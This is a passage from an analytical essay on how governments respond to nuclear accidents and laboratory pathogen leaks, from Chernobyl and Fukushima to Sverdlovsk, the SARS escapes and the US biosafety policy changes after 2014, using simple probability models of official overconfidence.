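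The speed of the 1986 agreement might suggest that Chernobyl had humbled governments everywhere. The condition for signing a treaty set out earlier suggests otherwise. A warning sent abroad does nothing for people living beside the failed reactor, so a state gains from a notification treaty mainly when someone else has an accident. Let q again be the chance of that accident and M the damage it would do across the border, and let r now be the share of the damage that a prompt warning would prevent. The treaty is then worth q × M × r. The main cost is having to admit an accident of one's own. If E is the cost of that admission in embarrassment and lost secrets, and p is the chance of having to make it, a state should sign when

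q × M × r > p × E

Suppose the chance of a foreign accident is 10 per cent, the damage is 400 units, and a warning would prevent a quarter of it. The treaty is worth 10 units. If an admission would cost 100 units, a government that puts its own risk at 10 per cent only breaks even, while one that puts it at 1 per cent gains 9 units. Overconfidence makes this kind of treaty more attractive, because a government that trusts its own reactors never expects to make the call. (A prompt warning may also spare it some of its neighbours' anger, which lowers E.)

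In 1986, governments rejected an automatic trigger based on domestic emergency measures and postponed dealing with liability. The United States opposed even mentioning advance planning for accidents. Some delegations hoped that the treaties would restore public confidence in nuclear power, so signing could help the nuclear industry as well as neighbouring countries.

The Soviet government's motives were more mixed. *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix, Director-General of the IAEA* (Henderson, 1986) records that Blix told Timothy Renton, a British minister, in November 1986 that the Soviet Union would not have cooperated in this way even three years earlier. Blix also thought the early IAEA visit had helped the Soviet authorities to reassure their own people. Openness earned the Soviet Union some goodwill abroad too. According to IAEA records, its ally Hungary thanked it at the September conference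 for its open and detailed account of the accident. The Soviet government could have behaved like this because it no longer trusted its nuclear ministries, or merely because it wanted to repair its reputation.

The Soviet government's request for outside review of its work is better evidence of doubt. In October 1989 it asked the IAEA to arrange an international assessment of its plans for people living in contaminated areas and its measures to protect their health. By then it was also under strong pressure from its citizens, so the request may reflect their distrust as much as the leadership's.

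Other governments invited outsiders too. Before Chernobyl, the IAEA's operational safety teams had gone mostly to developing countries, with France as an exception. In 1986 West Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden all asked for a team. By the end of 1995, all but three of the IAEA's members with working power reactors had received one. A good report could help a government defend nuclear power to its voters. Still, these governments had exposed their own plants to foreign criticism when no treaty required it, and most had never had a serious reactor accident.

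## Whether the accident has to happen at home

Governments hear about far more accidents abroad than they suffer at home. If they learned equally from both, a domestic accident would correct national overconfidence no more than a foreign one would. Chernobyl and Fukushima are useful tests because many governments with their own reactors had to decide what the same accident meant for them.

### Explaining Chernobyl away

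Within days of the explosion at Chernobyl, Carl Walske, who headed the American nuclear industry's trade association, told reporters that he did not think such an accident was possible in the United States. He was more careful in *Lessons of Chernobyl*, written that autumn, but still expected that the country had already learned most of the safety lessons from Three Mile Island. The NRC largely agreed. In 1989 it concluded in *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* that its rules needed no immediate changes, although it recommended more work on subjects including containment, fires and emergency planning.

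Walske reminded readers that before Chernobyl the world's commercial reactors had run safely for almost 4,000 reactor-years, nearly 1,000 of them in the United States. This counts foreign reactors as evidence when they run well. Take the government in the earlier illustration, which starts out 90 per cent confident in the low rate of core melts. If it counts only American experience, at least one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, its belief in the low rate falls to about 41 per cent. If it counts the whole world's, at least two melts in 4,000 reactor-years, its belief falls to about 15 per cent. There may be good technical reasons to leave Soviet reactors out, but then their safe years have to go too. (Walske's own confidence rested mainly on engineering analysis rather than on this record.)

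British officials made the same argument. Lord Marshall, who ran the state electricity company, thought that Britain would probably not have licensed the Soviet design and that the accident might not prove very much (Marshall, 1986, *National report*). He considered public perception the industry's biggest task, almost more important than technical improvement.

Hansard's *Chernobyl accident causes* records that, that November, a peer asked Viscount Davidson, speaking for the government, whether he ruled out a similar accident in Britain through human error. Davidson replied that it would be foolish to rule out anything, "but so far as I know I do rule it out." Another peer asked whether an international agency should have powers of inspection, and Davidson answered that Britain already had a very good inspectorate. His answers illustrate the link between confidence at home and reluctance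 to accept foreign oversight.

France got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Radioactive dust had already reached eastern France when the agriculture ministry announced on 6 May that the country had been entirely spared from the fallout because of its distance from the accident.

Japan's reaction is the best documented, because the foreign ministry later declassified its papers. Japan hosted a summit of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies that opened eight days after the explosion. A secret government plan of 1 May centred on reaffirming the need for nuclear power. According to The Japan Times' *Japan downplayed Chernobyl concerns at G-7 for energy policy's sake* (2017), Japan got references to "radiation" and to "concerns" about the accident removed from the draft statement. A Japanese official who worked on the summit recalled that nobody in the government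 or the industry thought Japan's plants might be dangerous too.

Other members had little reason to object to Japan's statement. The British cabinet secretary, Robert Armstrong, expected it to suit Britain, according to the catalogue entry for his minute *Chernobyl*. The United States was at first reluctant to criticise the Soviet Union because the two were negotiating over nuclear weapons, according to *Papers show ministry played down Chernobyl nuclear disaster*.

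The same secret Japanese plan also called for an international system for sharing information about nuclear accidents. A government that saw no danger in its own reactors could therefore sincerely support a notification agreement, as expected from the earlier calculation for such treaties.

### How far the design argument was right

Western officials were right that their reactors would not explode in the particular way Chernobyl did. In a light-water reactor, the most common Western type, ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. If the water boils away, the chain reaction weakens, whereas in Chernobyl's RBMK reactor it sped up. Most light-water reactors also stand inside a strong containment building, and the one at Three Mile Island had worked.

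But a light-water reactor's core can still melt, and containments vary. In June 1986 Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, warned the industry about the Mark I, a small containment that General Electric had designed for many of its reactors. Citing WASH-1400, he said it had about a 90 per cent chance of failing in a severe accident. Five of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, had a Mark I.

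Britain could not appeal to containment as the Americans did, because most of its reactors had no containment dome. They also used graphite, as Chernobyl did. Their defenders could fairly point out that their coolant was carbon dioxide gas, which cannot boil. But in 1957 a fire in a graphite reactor at Windscale, which made plutonium for weapons, had spread radioactivity over England. Three decades later, this serious domestic accident had not made British officials any humbler.

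One American reactor did resemble the one at Chernobyl. The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium and electricity, and it had a graphite core and no containment dome, as the Los Angeles Times' *Critical Safety Issues Overlooked at Nuclear Plant, 3 Professors Charge* reported. The Department of Energy reviewed it after Chernobyl and found that its other barriers could hold back a radioactive release. The department still shut it down for safety work in January 1987 and never restarted it. Falling demand for plutonium contributed to that decision, but the case suggests that American officials could learn from a Soviet accident when they could not deny that the reactors were similar.

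The part of the argument that depended on containment has since weakened. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of the Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming that has no conventional containment building. In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons*, Lyman (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objects that the agency is giving up the feature it had long cited as the main difference from Chernobyl. Supporters of such designs reply that the coolant is not under high pressure, so a building has less force to contain. That may be true, but a regulator that accepts it can no longer rely on the old comparison with Chernobyl.

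### Japan's safety myth

Japan then had an accident at home, before Fukushima. On 30 September 1999, workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura used a bucket to pour uranium solution into a tank. They put in about seven times the permitted amount, which started a chain reaction. The radiation killed two of them. The official task force's tentative count of people exposed was 150.

According to The Japan Times (1999), the government task force attributed the accident to unsafe work, but also found that the company had knowingly written improper manuals and that government inspections had been ineffective. It told the country to drop the myth that nuclear power was "absolutely safe". The phrase "safety myth" became common after Fukushima, more than eleven years after the task force had named the problem.

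In 2001 the Japanese government created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), but put it inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Officials could also treat the Tokaimura accident as an oddity, because it happened at a small fuel plant where workers used buckets, not at a power reactor. The accident met every condition for a domestic corrective, including an official admission of overconfidence, but the correction did not extend to power reactors.

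### Fukushima and the parliamentary inquiry

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The operating reactors shut down and diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site and disabled nearly all of the generators. Without power for cooling, three cores melted. Hydrogen exploded in the reactor buildings, and more than 160,000 people left their homes.

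Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry, the first independent commission in its history. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former head of Japan's science council, chaired the ten-member commission. It had legal power to demand documents, questioned 1,167 people over a total of more than 900 hours, held public hearings and surveyed over 10,000 evacuees. It did not consider whether Japan should keep using nuclear power. In July 2012 it concluded that the accident was "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented.

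The commission based this mainly on what TEPCO and NISA already knew. Both had understood since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power, but NISA had not made TEPCO act. In the early 1990s, when safety officials considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, they had asked the power companies to help write the explanation of why this was unnecessary. The commission called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it regulated. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) also treats regulatory failure as one of the main causes.

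Foreign experience could have helped Japan too. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment for cooling a badly damaged reactor. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell TEPCO about them. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

In his foreword to the English edition, Kurokawa went further and traced the disaster to Japanese culture, including obedience and reluctance to question authority. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) reported that the commission had blamed this culture rather than any one organisation. Blaming culture spreads responsibility so widely within Japan that nobody in particular has to change, and it lets other governments regard the accident as a Japanese problem. Yet the Kemeny Commission had found a complacent regulator and ignored warnings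 in Pennsylvania, and Japanese culture can hardly explain those.

### What Japan changed, and its return to nuclear power

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry. New standards issued in 2013 applied to old reactors as well as new ones. They require protection against larger earthquakes and tsunamis, and backup systems that could keep a reactor safe after an aircraft attack. They also call for portable emergency equipment, an approach that Japan took from the United States, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Japan's new regulatory standards for nuclear power and reprocessing plants*.

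These reforms went far beyond retraining and were expensive. Before the accident, 54 reactors supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity, and within 14 months all of them had stopped. By September 2026 only 15 had restarted (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). Japanese reactors generated 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology, *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData*, 2026), roughly a third of their 2010 output.

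In its energy plan of February 2025, the government promised to make the greatest possible use of nuclear power, partly because data centres for AI will need electricity. In July 2026 it announced that Japan would build two to five replacement reactors for the 2040s, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). In January 2026 TEPCO itself restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on the west coast. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that by June the plant was helping Japan through a global oil crisis, but that its spent fuel pools were likely to be full within five years. In November TEPCO postponed a second restart there after finding a construction problem, according to Paraskova (2026) in *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*.

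A postponement for safety reasons is some evidence that caution has lasted. The case of the Hamaoka plant, which stands in an area where seismologists expect a great earthquake, is evidence that it has not. In January 2026 the plant's owner, Chubu Electric, admitted to problems with the earthquake data in its restart application. According to outside investigators, staff were suspected of understating possible shaking because senior managers were pressing them over delays. The falsification had begun by about 2012, roughly a year after the Fukushima accident. Managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. Chubu's president and chairman have resigned, and the company said in September that it would withdraw the application.

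The new regulator had been reviewing Hamaoka since 2014. It may deserve some credit, because its demands were strict enough that the company felt a need to cheat. But the company still treated the safety review as an obstacle, even though it had watched Fukushima on television and the prime minister had asked it to shut Hamaoka in May 2011. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries into the accident, had doubted early on that the people responsible for nuclear safety had come to put the public before the power companies.

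### Countries that changed course over someone else's accident

Accidents abroad can also turn a country against a dangerous technology. Germany moved furthest from nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, further than Japan itself, without having had a comparable accident. Italy had already closed its plants after Chernobyl.

| Country | Accident abroad | Nuclear share of electricity at the time | Decision |
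|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Chernobyl | Under 5% | Closed all plants by 1990 |
| France | Chernobyl | About two-thirds | Continued its programme |
| Britain | Chernobyl | About a fifth | Continued, and approved a new plant |
| Germany | Fukushima | About 22% | Closed all plants by 2023 |
| Switzerland | Fukushima | About 40% | No new plants, but existing ones may keep running |

In November 1987, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, including who could decide where to build plants. None would have closed a reactor, but large majorities voted against the nuclear industry's position on all three, and politicians took this as a rejection of nuclear power. Nuclear plants supplied less than a twentieth of the country's electricity, so giving them up was fairly easy. A later government tried to revive nuclear power, but Italians voted again three months after Fukushima,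 and about 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

Germany appears to have changed its mind about nuclear power suddenly, after an accident abroad. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the Japanese tsunami of March 2011, it suspended the extension and ordered the oldest plants to shut down. By the end of June parliament had voted to close all the reactors by 2022, though an energy crisis delayed the last closures until April 2023. Merkel told parliament that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power because she had not expected such an accident in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. After Chernobyl in 1986, Western politicians could tell themselves that Soviet engineers were careless, but it was hard to say that of Japanese engineers.

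Merkel may have been sincere, but she also had a political incentive to order the suspension, since two German states were to vote on 27 March 2011. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economy minister linked the suspension to those elections, though the industry federation said that its minutes were wrong. The Greens won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed for almost six decades. In May, the government's reactor experts reported that German plants were fairly robust. They had not greatly raised their estimate of the risk, but the government was no longer willing to defend as much risk.

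The decision also in effect restored an earlier plan, which Merkel's own government had weakened a few months before. Germany's Social Democrats had adopted a policy of leaving nuclear power after Chernobyl, and in 2002 they and the Greens passed a law to phase it out gradually. A foreign accident had therefore changed German policy slowly, by converting an opposition party that later took office. Something similar could have happened in Britain. The Spectator (1986) noted that Labour was committed to phasing out nuclear power after Chernobyl, but Labour lost the 1987 election and the Conservatives kept building nuclear plants.

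Switzerland shows that a country that depends heavily on nuclear power can still change its policy. In May 2011 its government decided not to replace the country's reactors when they closed, and in 2017 voters approved a ban on new ones, though in 2016 they had refused to set early closing dates for the existing plants. Giving up reactors that have not been built costs much less than shutting working ones. Swiss voters had also imposed a ten-year halt on new plants in 1990, after Chernobyl, so organised opposition was already strong by 2011.

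Bettina Wittneben gave a similar explanation in *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* (2012), which compared Germany with Britain. Wittneben pointed to Germany's upcoming elections, its longer history of resistance to nuclear power, its trust in renewable energy, its media's coverage of the accident and a feeling of cultural closeness to Japan. A comparison of two countries cannot establish how much each of these five factors mattered.

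Surveys that follow the same people over time give firmer evidence about opinion. *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015) used such surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germans worried significantly more about the environment, probably in part because they imagined a similar meltdown in a German reactor. Support for the Greens rose across Germany, but in Switzerland and Britain it rose only among people who lived near reactors.

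An accident at home still has a stronger effect on opinion. In spring 2011 the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries what they thought of nuclear power and what they had thought before the earthquake. Support fell from 57 to 49 per cent overall, and from 62 to 39 per cent in Japan. People may misremember their earlier opinions, but the difference between the two falls is large. The German decision is more striking because Japanese opinion changed much more, yet Japanese governments later returned to nuclear power. Japan imports most of its fuel and cannot buy electricity from its neighbours, whereas Germany had coal, a growing supply of renewable power and cables to the rest of Europe.

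### Why Fukushima produced less law than Chernobyl

Chernobyl and Fukushima both received the highest grade, 7, on the international scale of nuclear events. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months. In September 2011 the IAEA's members responded to Fukushima with an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which asked countries to reassess their plants, strengthen their regulators and invite foreign reviewers, but made none of this compulsory. Yukiya Amano, the agency's Japanese director general, had suggested that international teams review one reactor in ten within three years, but governments kept such reviews voluntary.

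In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a stronger measure, an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the 1994 treaty under which governments review one another's reports. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the amendment would have required plants to be designed and built with the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happened, preventing long-term contamination outside the site. Owners would also have had to improve existing plants with the same objectives in mind, which was the costly part.

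Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that the United States, Russia and Canada opposed the amendment, while other European countries gave it tentative support. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, mostly in old plants, and Russia exported the most reactors. The two countries worked together against the amendment even as they quarrelled over Ukraine, according to diplomats cited by Swissinfo.

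Opponents also argued that ratification would take a long time, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). This concern was reasonable, because an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, which meant 58 of the 77, and then binds only those that have ratified it. The parties could have been under two sets of rules for years. But if delay had been the only objection, governments could have adopted the amendment and followed it voluntarily in the meantime.

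When it became clear in February 2015 that the amendment would not win consensus, the conference's president, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, proposed a declaration instead, and every party accepted it. The IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) applies the Swiss objectives to new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and reasonably practicable improvements, but leaves each government to judge what is practicable. It is a political commitment without legal force. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called it a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved.

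The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, attributes the quick treaties after Chernobyl partly to the harm across borders and partly to the IAEA, which could bring states together and draft a text. The agency was just as available after Fukushima in 2011, so of the two, only cross-border harm can explain the different responses. Japan's regulator estimated the release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's, and the wind carried most of it over the Pacific, so the damage that reached other countries (M in the earlier notation) was much smaller. Both accidents are rated 7, the highest grade on the scale, so the ratings do not show this difference.

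The easy treaties were also already in place. In 1986 no general treaty obliged a state to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident, and promising to do so was a small commitment. By 2011 states had a treaty on warning, another on assistance and a third on reactor safety. The next useful step was to tell governments how to rebuild their own plants, and this made C, the cost of being bound, far higher. Governments that believed their reactors already met the standard would see little benefit, while those that doubted it would face the largest bills.

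Governments for which the step was easier did take it. In July 2014 the European Union wrote objectives much like the Swiss ones into law for its own members, which already had common institutions to enforce them. Japan also accepted a new obligation in January 2015, when it joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a 1997 treaty under which states contribute to a fund for victims of a nuclear accident. Its accession brought the treaty into force. Japan wanted foreign companies to help clean up Fukushima, and the treaty protects foreign suppliers from lawsuits by directing claims to a plant's operator. That may have been a stronger reason for joining than humility.

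## Laboratory leaks: concealment, disputed causes and national rules

Escaped pathogens are much harder to trace than radioactive fallout. When radioactive dust reached Sweden in April 1986, Swedish scientists soon worked out that it came from a Soviet reactor. But most of the germs that laboratories study also circulate in animals or people, and an infection from a broken vial looks the same as one from a sick cow. People may fall ill weeks after the escape, by which time they have travelled and perhaps infected others. Genetic sequencing can match a patient's germ to a laboratory's stock, but only if investigators can examine the stock, and a secret military institute is unlikely to let them.

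In 1977 an influenza virus almost identical to strains from around 1950 spread across the world. Despite this genetic clue, scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. The Option Space lists clear attribution among the conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a disaster, and laboratory leaks often don't meet that condition.

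Uncertainty about the cause also makes it easier for a government to stay overconfident. Suppose that natural outbreaks of a disease occur in a city once in 50 years. The city has a laboratory that leaks either once in 1,000 years or once in 50, and the government is 90 per cent confident in the lower rate. If investigators prove that the laboratory caused an outbreak, that confidence should fall to about 31 per cent. If nobody can tell where the outbreak came from, it should fall only to about 83 per cent.

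In the second case, the government will estimate a chance of about 13 per cent that its laboratory was responsible. A foreign government that initially considered the two leak rates equally likely would estimate 34 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same facts, so they can disagree about an outbreak without either one lying.

### How often laboratories leak

Nobody knows the true rate of laboratory infections and escapes. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports for *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023). They found 309 infections among people who worked or studied in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 accidental escapes. In 12 of the escapes, the pathogen got outside the facility's containment. About 69 per cent of the infections resulted from mistakes in procedure.

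Most of the escapes made nobody ill, but in 2019 a leak from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people with brucellosis, a bacterial disease that normally spreads from livestock. The factory had reportedly used expired disinfectant.

The United States accounted for 7 of the 16 escapes and more than three-quarters of the infections, which may only mean that Americans publish more of their accidents. As Blacksell and colleagues point out, no global rule requires laboratories to report accidents, and doctors often can't tell whether a laboratory worker caught a common disease at work or at home. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, a newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It covered more years and drew on more reports, so the larger total doesn't show that accidents have become more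 common. Nuclear regulators know how many reactors have melted down and how long the others have run, but governments have no equivalent figures against which to check their confidence in their laboratories.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Starting in April 1979, at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, died of anthrax over about six weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax had long been present in the region's livestock, and sheep south of the city had died of it that month. Local authorities burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and put up posters about the danger. But fire brigades also washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which makes little sense if the danger was in the food.

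That autumn a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American intelligence analysts re-examined old satellite images and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. If the site was making biological weapons, the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing them. American officials accused it of violating the treaty, and the Soviet news agency replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

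Some well-informed outsiders believed the Soviet account. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he doubted that a leak had caused the deaths. In 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented their case in the United States, he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". The American analysts were right about the leak but wrong about how the later victims were infected. They believed that inhaled anthrax kills within days, so they assumed that these victims had eaten meat from animals that the leak had infected. Studies from the 1950s had already indicated that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause illness.

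Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and a team went in 1992 and 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) is based instead on gravestones, interviews with families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation.

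They first mapped where 66 of the patients had probably spent their days in early April. For 60 of them, this was within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the city, livestock had died in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away.

Five of the victims were army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that Compound 19 had released a cloud of spores that day. They estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and almost a gram, though American weapons experts thought they must have weighed pounds. People from the Soviet programme later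 said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax plant.

### What the Soviet leadership did about it

The accident did change Soviet behaviour, but the leadership apparently learned only that an anthrax factory should not be in a large city. Boris Yeltsin, the regional party chief in 1979 and later Russia's president, said that the head of the KGB had telephoned the defence minister and ordered the military to scrap the production plant. The military instead moved the work elsewhere. A new plant in the remote town of Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, developed a strain three times as lethal.

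Soviet officials kept concealing the cause of the Sverdlovsk accident despite Gorbachev's policy of openness. Internal papers that the journalist David Hoffman published, and describes in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), show that they decided in December 1989 to keep blaming natural causes. A few weeks later the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that sharing information would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about biological weapons. The foreign ministry then withdrew the proposal.

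By then the Soviet Union had told foreign experts a great deal about Chernobyl. The difference is probably due to how damaging an admission would have been (E, in the earlier notation). Describing a reactor accident was embarrassing, but explaining the anthrax would have meant confessing that the country had broken a treaty for years.

Yeltsin admitted the truth to President George Bush in February 1992 and to the public that May. This was easier for him than for his predecessors, because he led a new state and could say the KGB and the military had deceived him. The military did not follow his example. In 1998 a Russian general who helped run the defence ministry's biological directorate denied that the base was responsible, and said a computer analysis had pointed to sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the base.

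### The inspection agreement of 1992

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's biological sites. The pressure for inspections came after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. The earlier leak in Sverdlovsk did not prompt the agreement. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the leak alerted Western governments but led to no concerted response. In 1986, partly because of suspicions about Sverdlovsk, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about unusual outbreaks, but that promise is not legally binding.

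Under the joint statement, which the US State Department published as *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia would allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow. For military sites, such as the one the anthrax had come from, the three governments promised only to set up a working group.

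For the first inspection, Russia held an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute and invited foreign observers. The observers asked all the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the investigators then reported that nothing improper was going on. According to Hansard (1994), British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by April 1994. At three of them they found signs of a weapons programme, such as large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings. Russian officials used legal definitions of a "site" to keep them out of neighbouring buildings, and never opened a military laboratory to them. A British minister told parliament that the working group had met only twice, both times in 1994 (Hansard, 1999). The process ended in 1996, when the American secretary of state did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister.

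Russia had insisted on equal treatment when its laboratories were inspected, so its inspectors also toured American drug factories. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly believes that the industry's anger over these visits contributed to a much larger failure in July 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

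### Three SARS escapes in eight months

The epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) that ended in July 2003 killed nearly 800 people. The virus then escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing between August 2003 and April 2004. Because it had almost disappeared from people, any new case looked suspicious, which gave investigators an advantage over those in Sverdlovsk. They still had to rule out a natural source, since four people in southern China apparently caught the virus from the environment that winter.

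Singapore was the most open of the three. A young researcher there caught SARS after working on West Nile virus at the Environmental Health Institute. The government appointed an 11-member panel led by a biosafety expert from the World Health Organization (WHO). According to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003), the panel found that the West Nile samples had been contaminated with SARS, and that the patient's virus closely matched the laboratory's strain. The panel also examined Singapore's other high-containment laboratories, found that their standards varied widely, and recommended a national law, certification and regular audits.

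The institute specialised in insect-borne diseases such as dengue. The *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003) explains that it had agreed to grow SARS virus during the epidemic because other researchers needed material for diagnostic tests. It stopped all high-containment work until it had carried out the panel's recommendations. The environment minister apologised on the radio and accepted responsibility, according to AFP's *Environment chief apologises for latest Singapore SARS case* (2003). In 2005 Singapore passed a law that regulates work with dangerous pathogens and requires laboratories to report accidents to the health ministry.

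In December 2003 a scientist at a military research institute in Taipei caught the virus after cleaning up spilled waste, then flew to Singapore for a conference before falling ill. The authorities traced 74 people who might have been exposed, and none caught it.

In Beijing, the virus did spread. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology became infected in the spring of 2004, and seven other people caught the disease. One of them, a researcher's mother, died. In May, investigators had not yet found a single source or mistake, according to WHO's *China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain* (2004). The Chinese inquiry later found that staff had taken the virus into an ordinary laboratory after trying to kill it with an unproven method.

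The government punished five senior officials, including Li Liming, the director of China's Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (Zhang 2004, *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*). It also changed the system, rather than blaming only individuals, by issuing national regulations on laboratory safety in November 2004.

All three governments accepted within months that a laboratory had been at fault. Singapore published its panel's findings in September 2003, but similar accidents still happened in Taipei and Beijing. *Singapore SARS case raises concerns* (Walgate) reports that after the Singapore case, a WHO expert called for a global system to keep laboratories up to standard. Governments did not create one, but Singapore and China wrote strict national rules after their own accidents, much as the United States had after Three Mile Island.

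### The American lapses of 2014

In June 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta tried and failed to kill some anthrax bacteria, then sent them to colleagues working without adequate protection. Dozens of staff might have inhaled spores. On 1 July a scientist clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington, found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. International agreement allows only two laboratories to keep that virus, neither of them at the NIH.

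The CDC then disclosed a third lapse. Months earlier, another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild influenza sample with H5N1, a deadly bird flu, and shipped it to a government poultry laboratory, where it killed chickens. The poultry scientists discovered the mistake in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it until July.

Nobody fell ill in any of these cases, and most research on near misses suggests that they would draw little reaction. But the CDC helps to regulate other laboratories, so its failures were hard to dismiss as the work of careless amateurs. Its director, Tom Frieden, closed two laboratories and halted shipments of biological material from the agency's high-containment laboratories.

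In October 2014 the White House went further and paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. None of the three accidents had involved such an experiment. Critics had wanted to restrict this research since 2011, when scientists in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made H5N1 pass between ferrets. In July 2014 a group of scientists cited the lapses in a public call to curtail it. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since critics already had a solution to propose when the accidents happened.

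A solution designed for a different problem may leave the original one in place. A ban on enhancing viruses, for example, does not prevent laboratories from mistaking live pathogens for dead ones. The Beijing institute and the CDC had both made this kind of mistake, and in 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an army site in Utah had for years sent out live anthrax that it believed was dead.

Federal policy on enhanced pathogens has changed three times since the pause:

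- In December 2017 the NIH ended the pause. Under a new framework, a government panel had to review proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It reviewed only a few projects in its first years.
- In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, which covered more pathogens and made research institutions responsible for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.
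- On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Until they do, the order pauses federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a broad term for work that makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible. It also ends such funding in China and other countries that the government considers hostile or poorly supervised.

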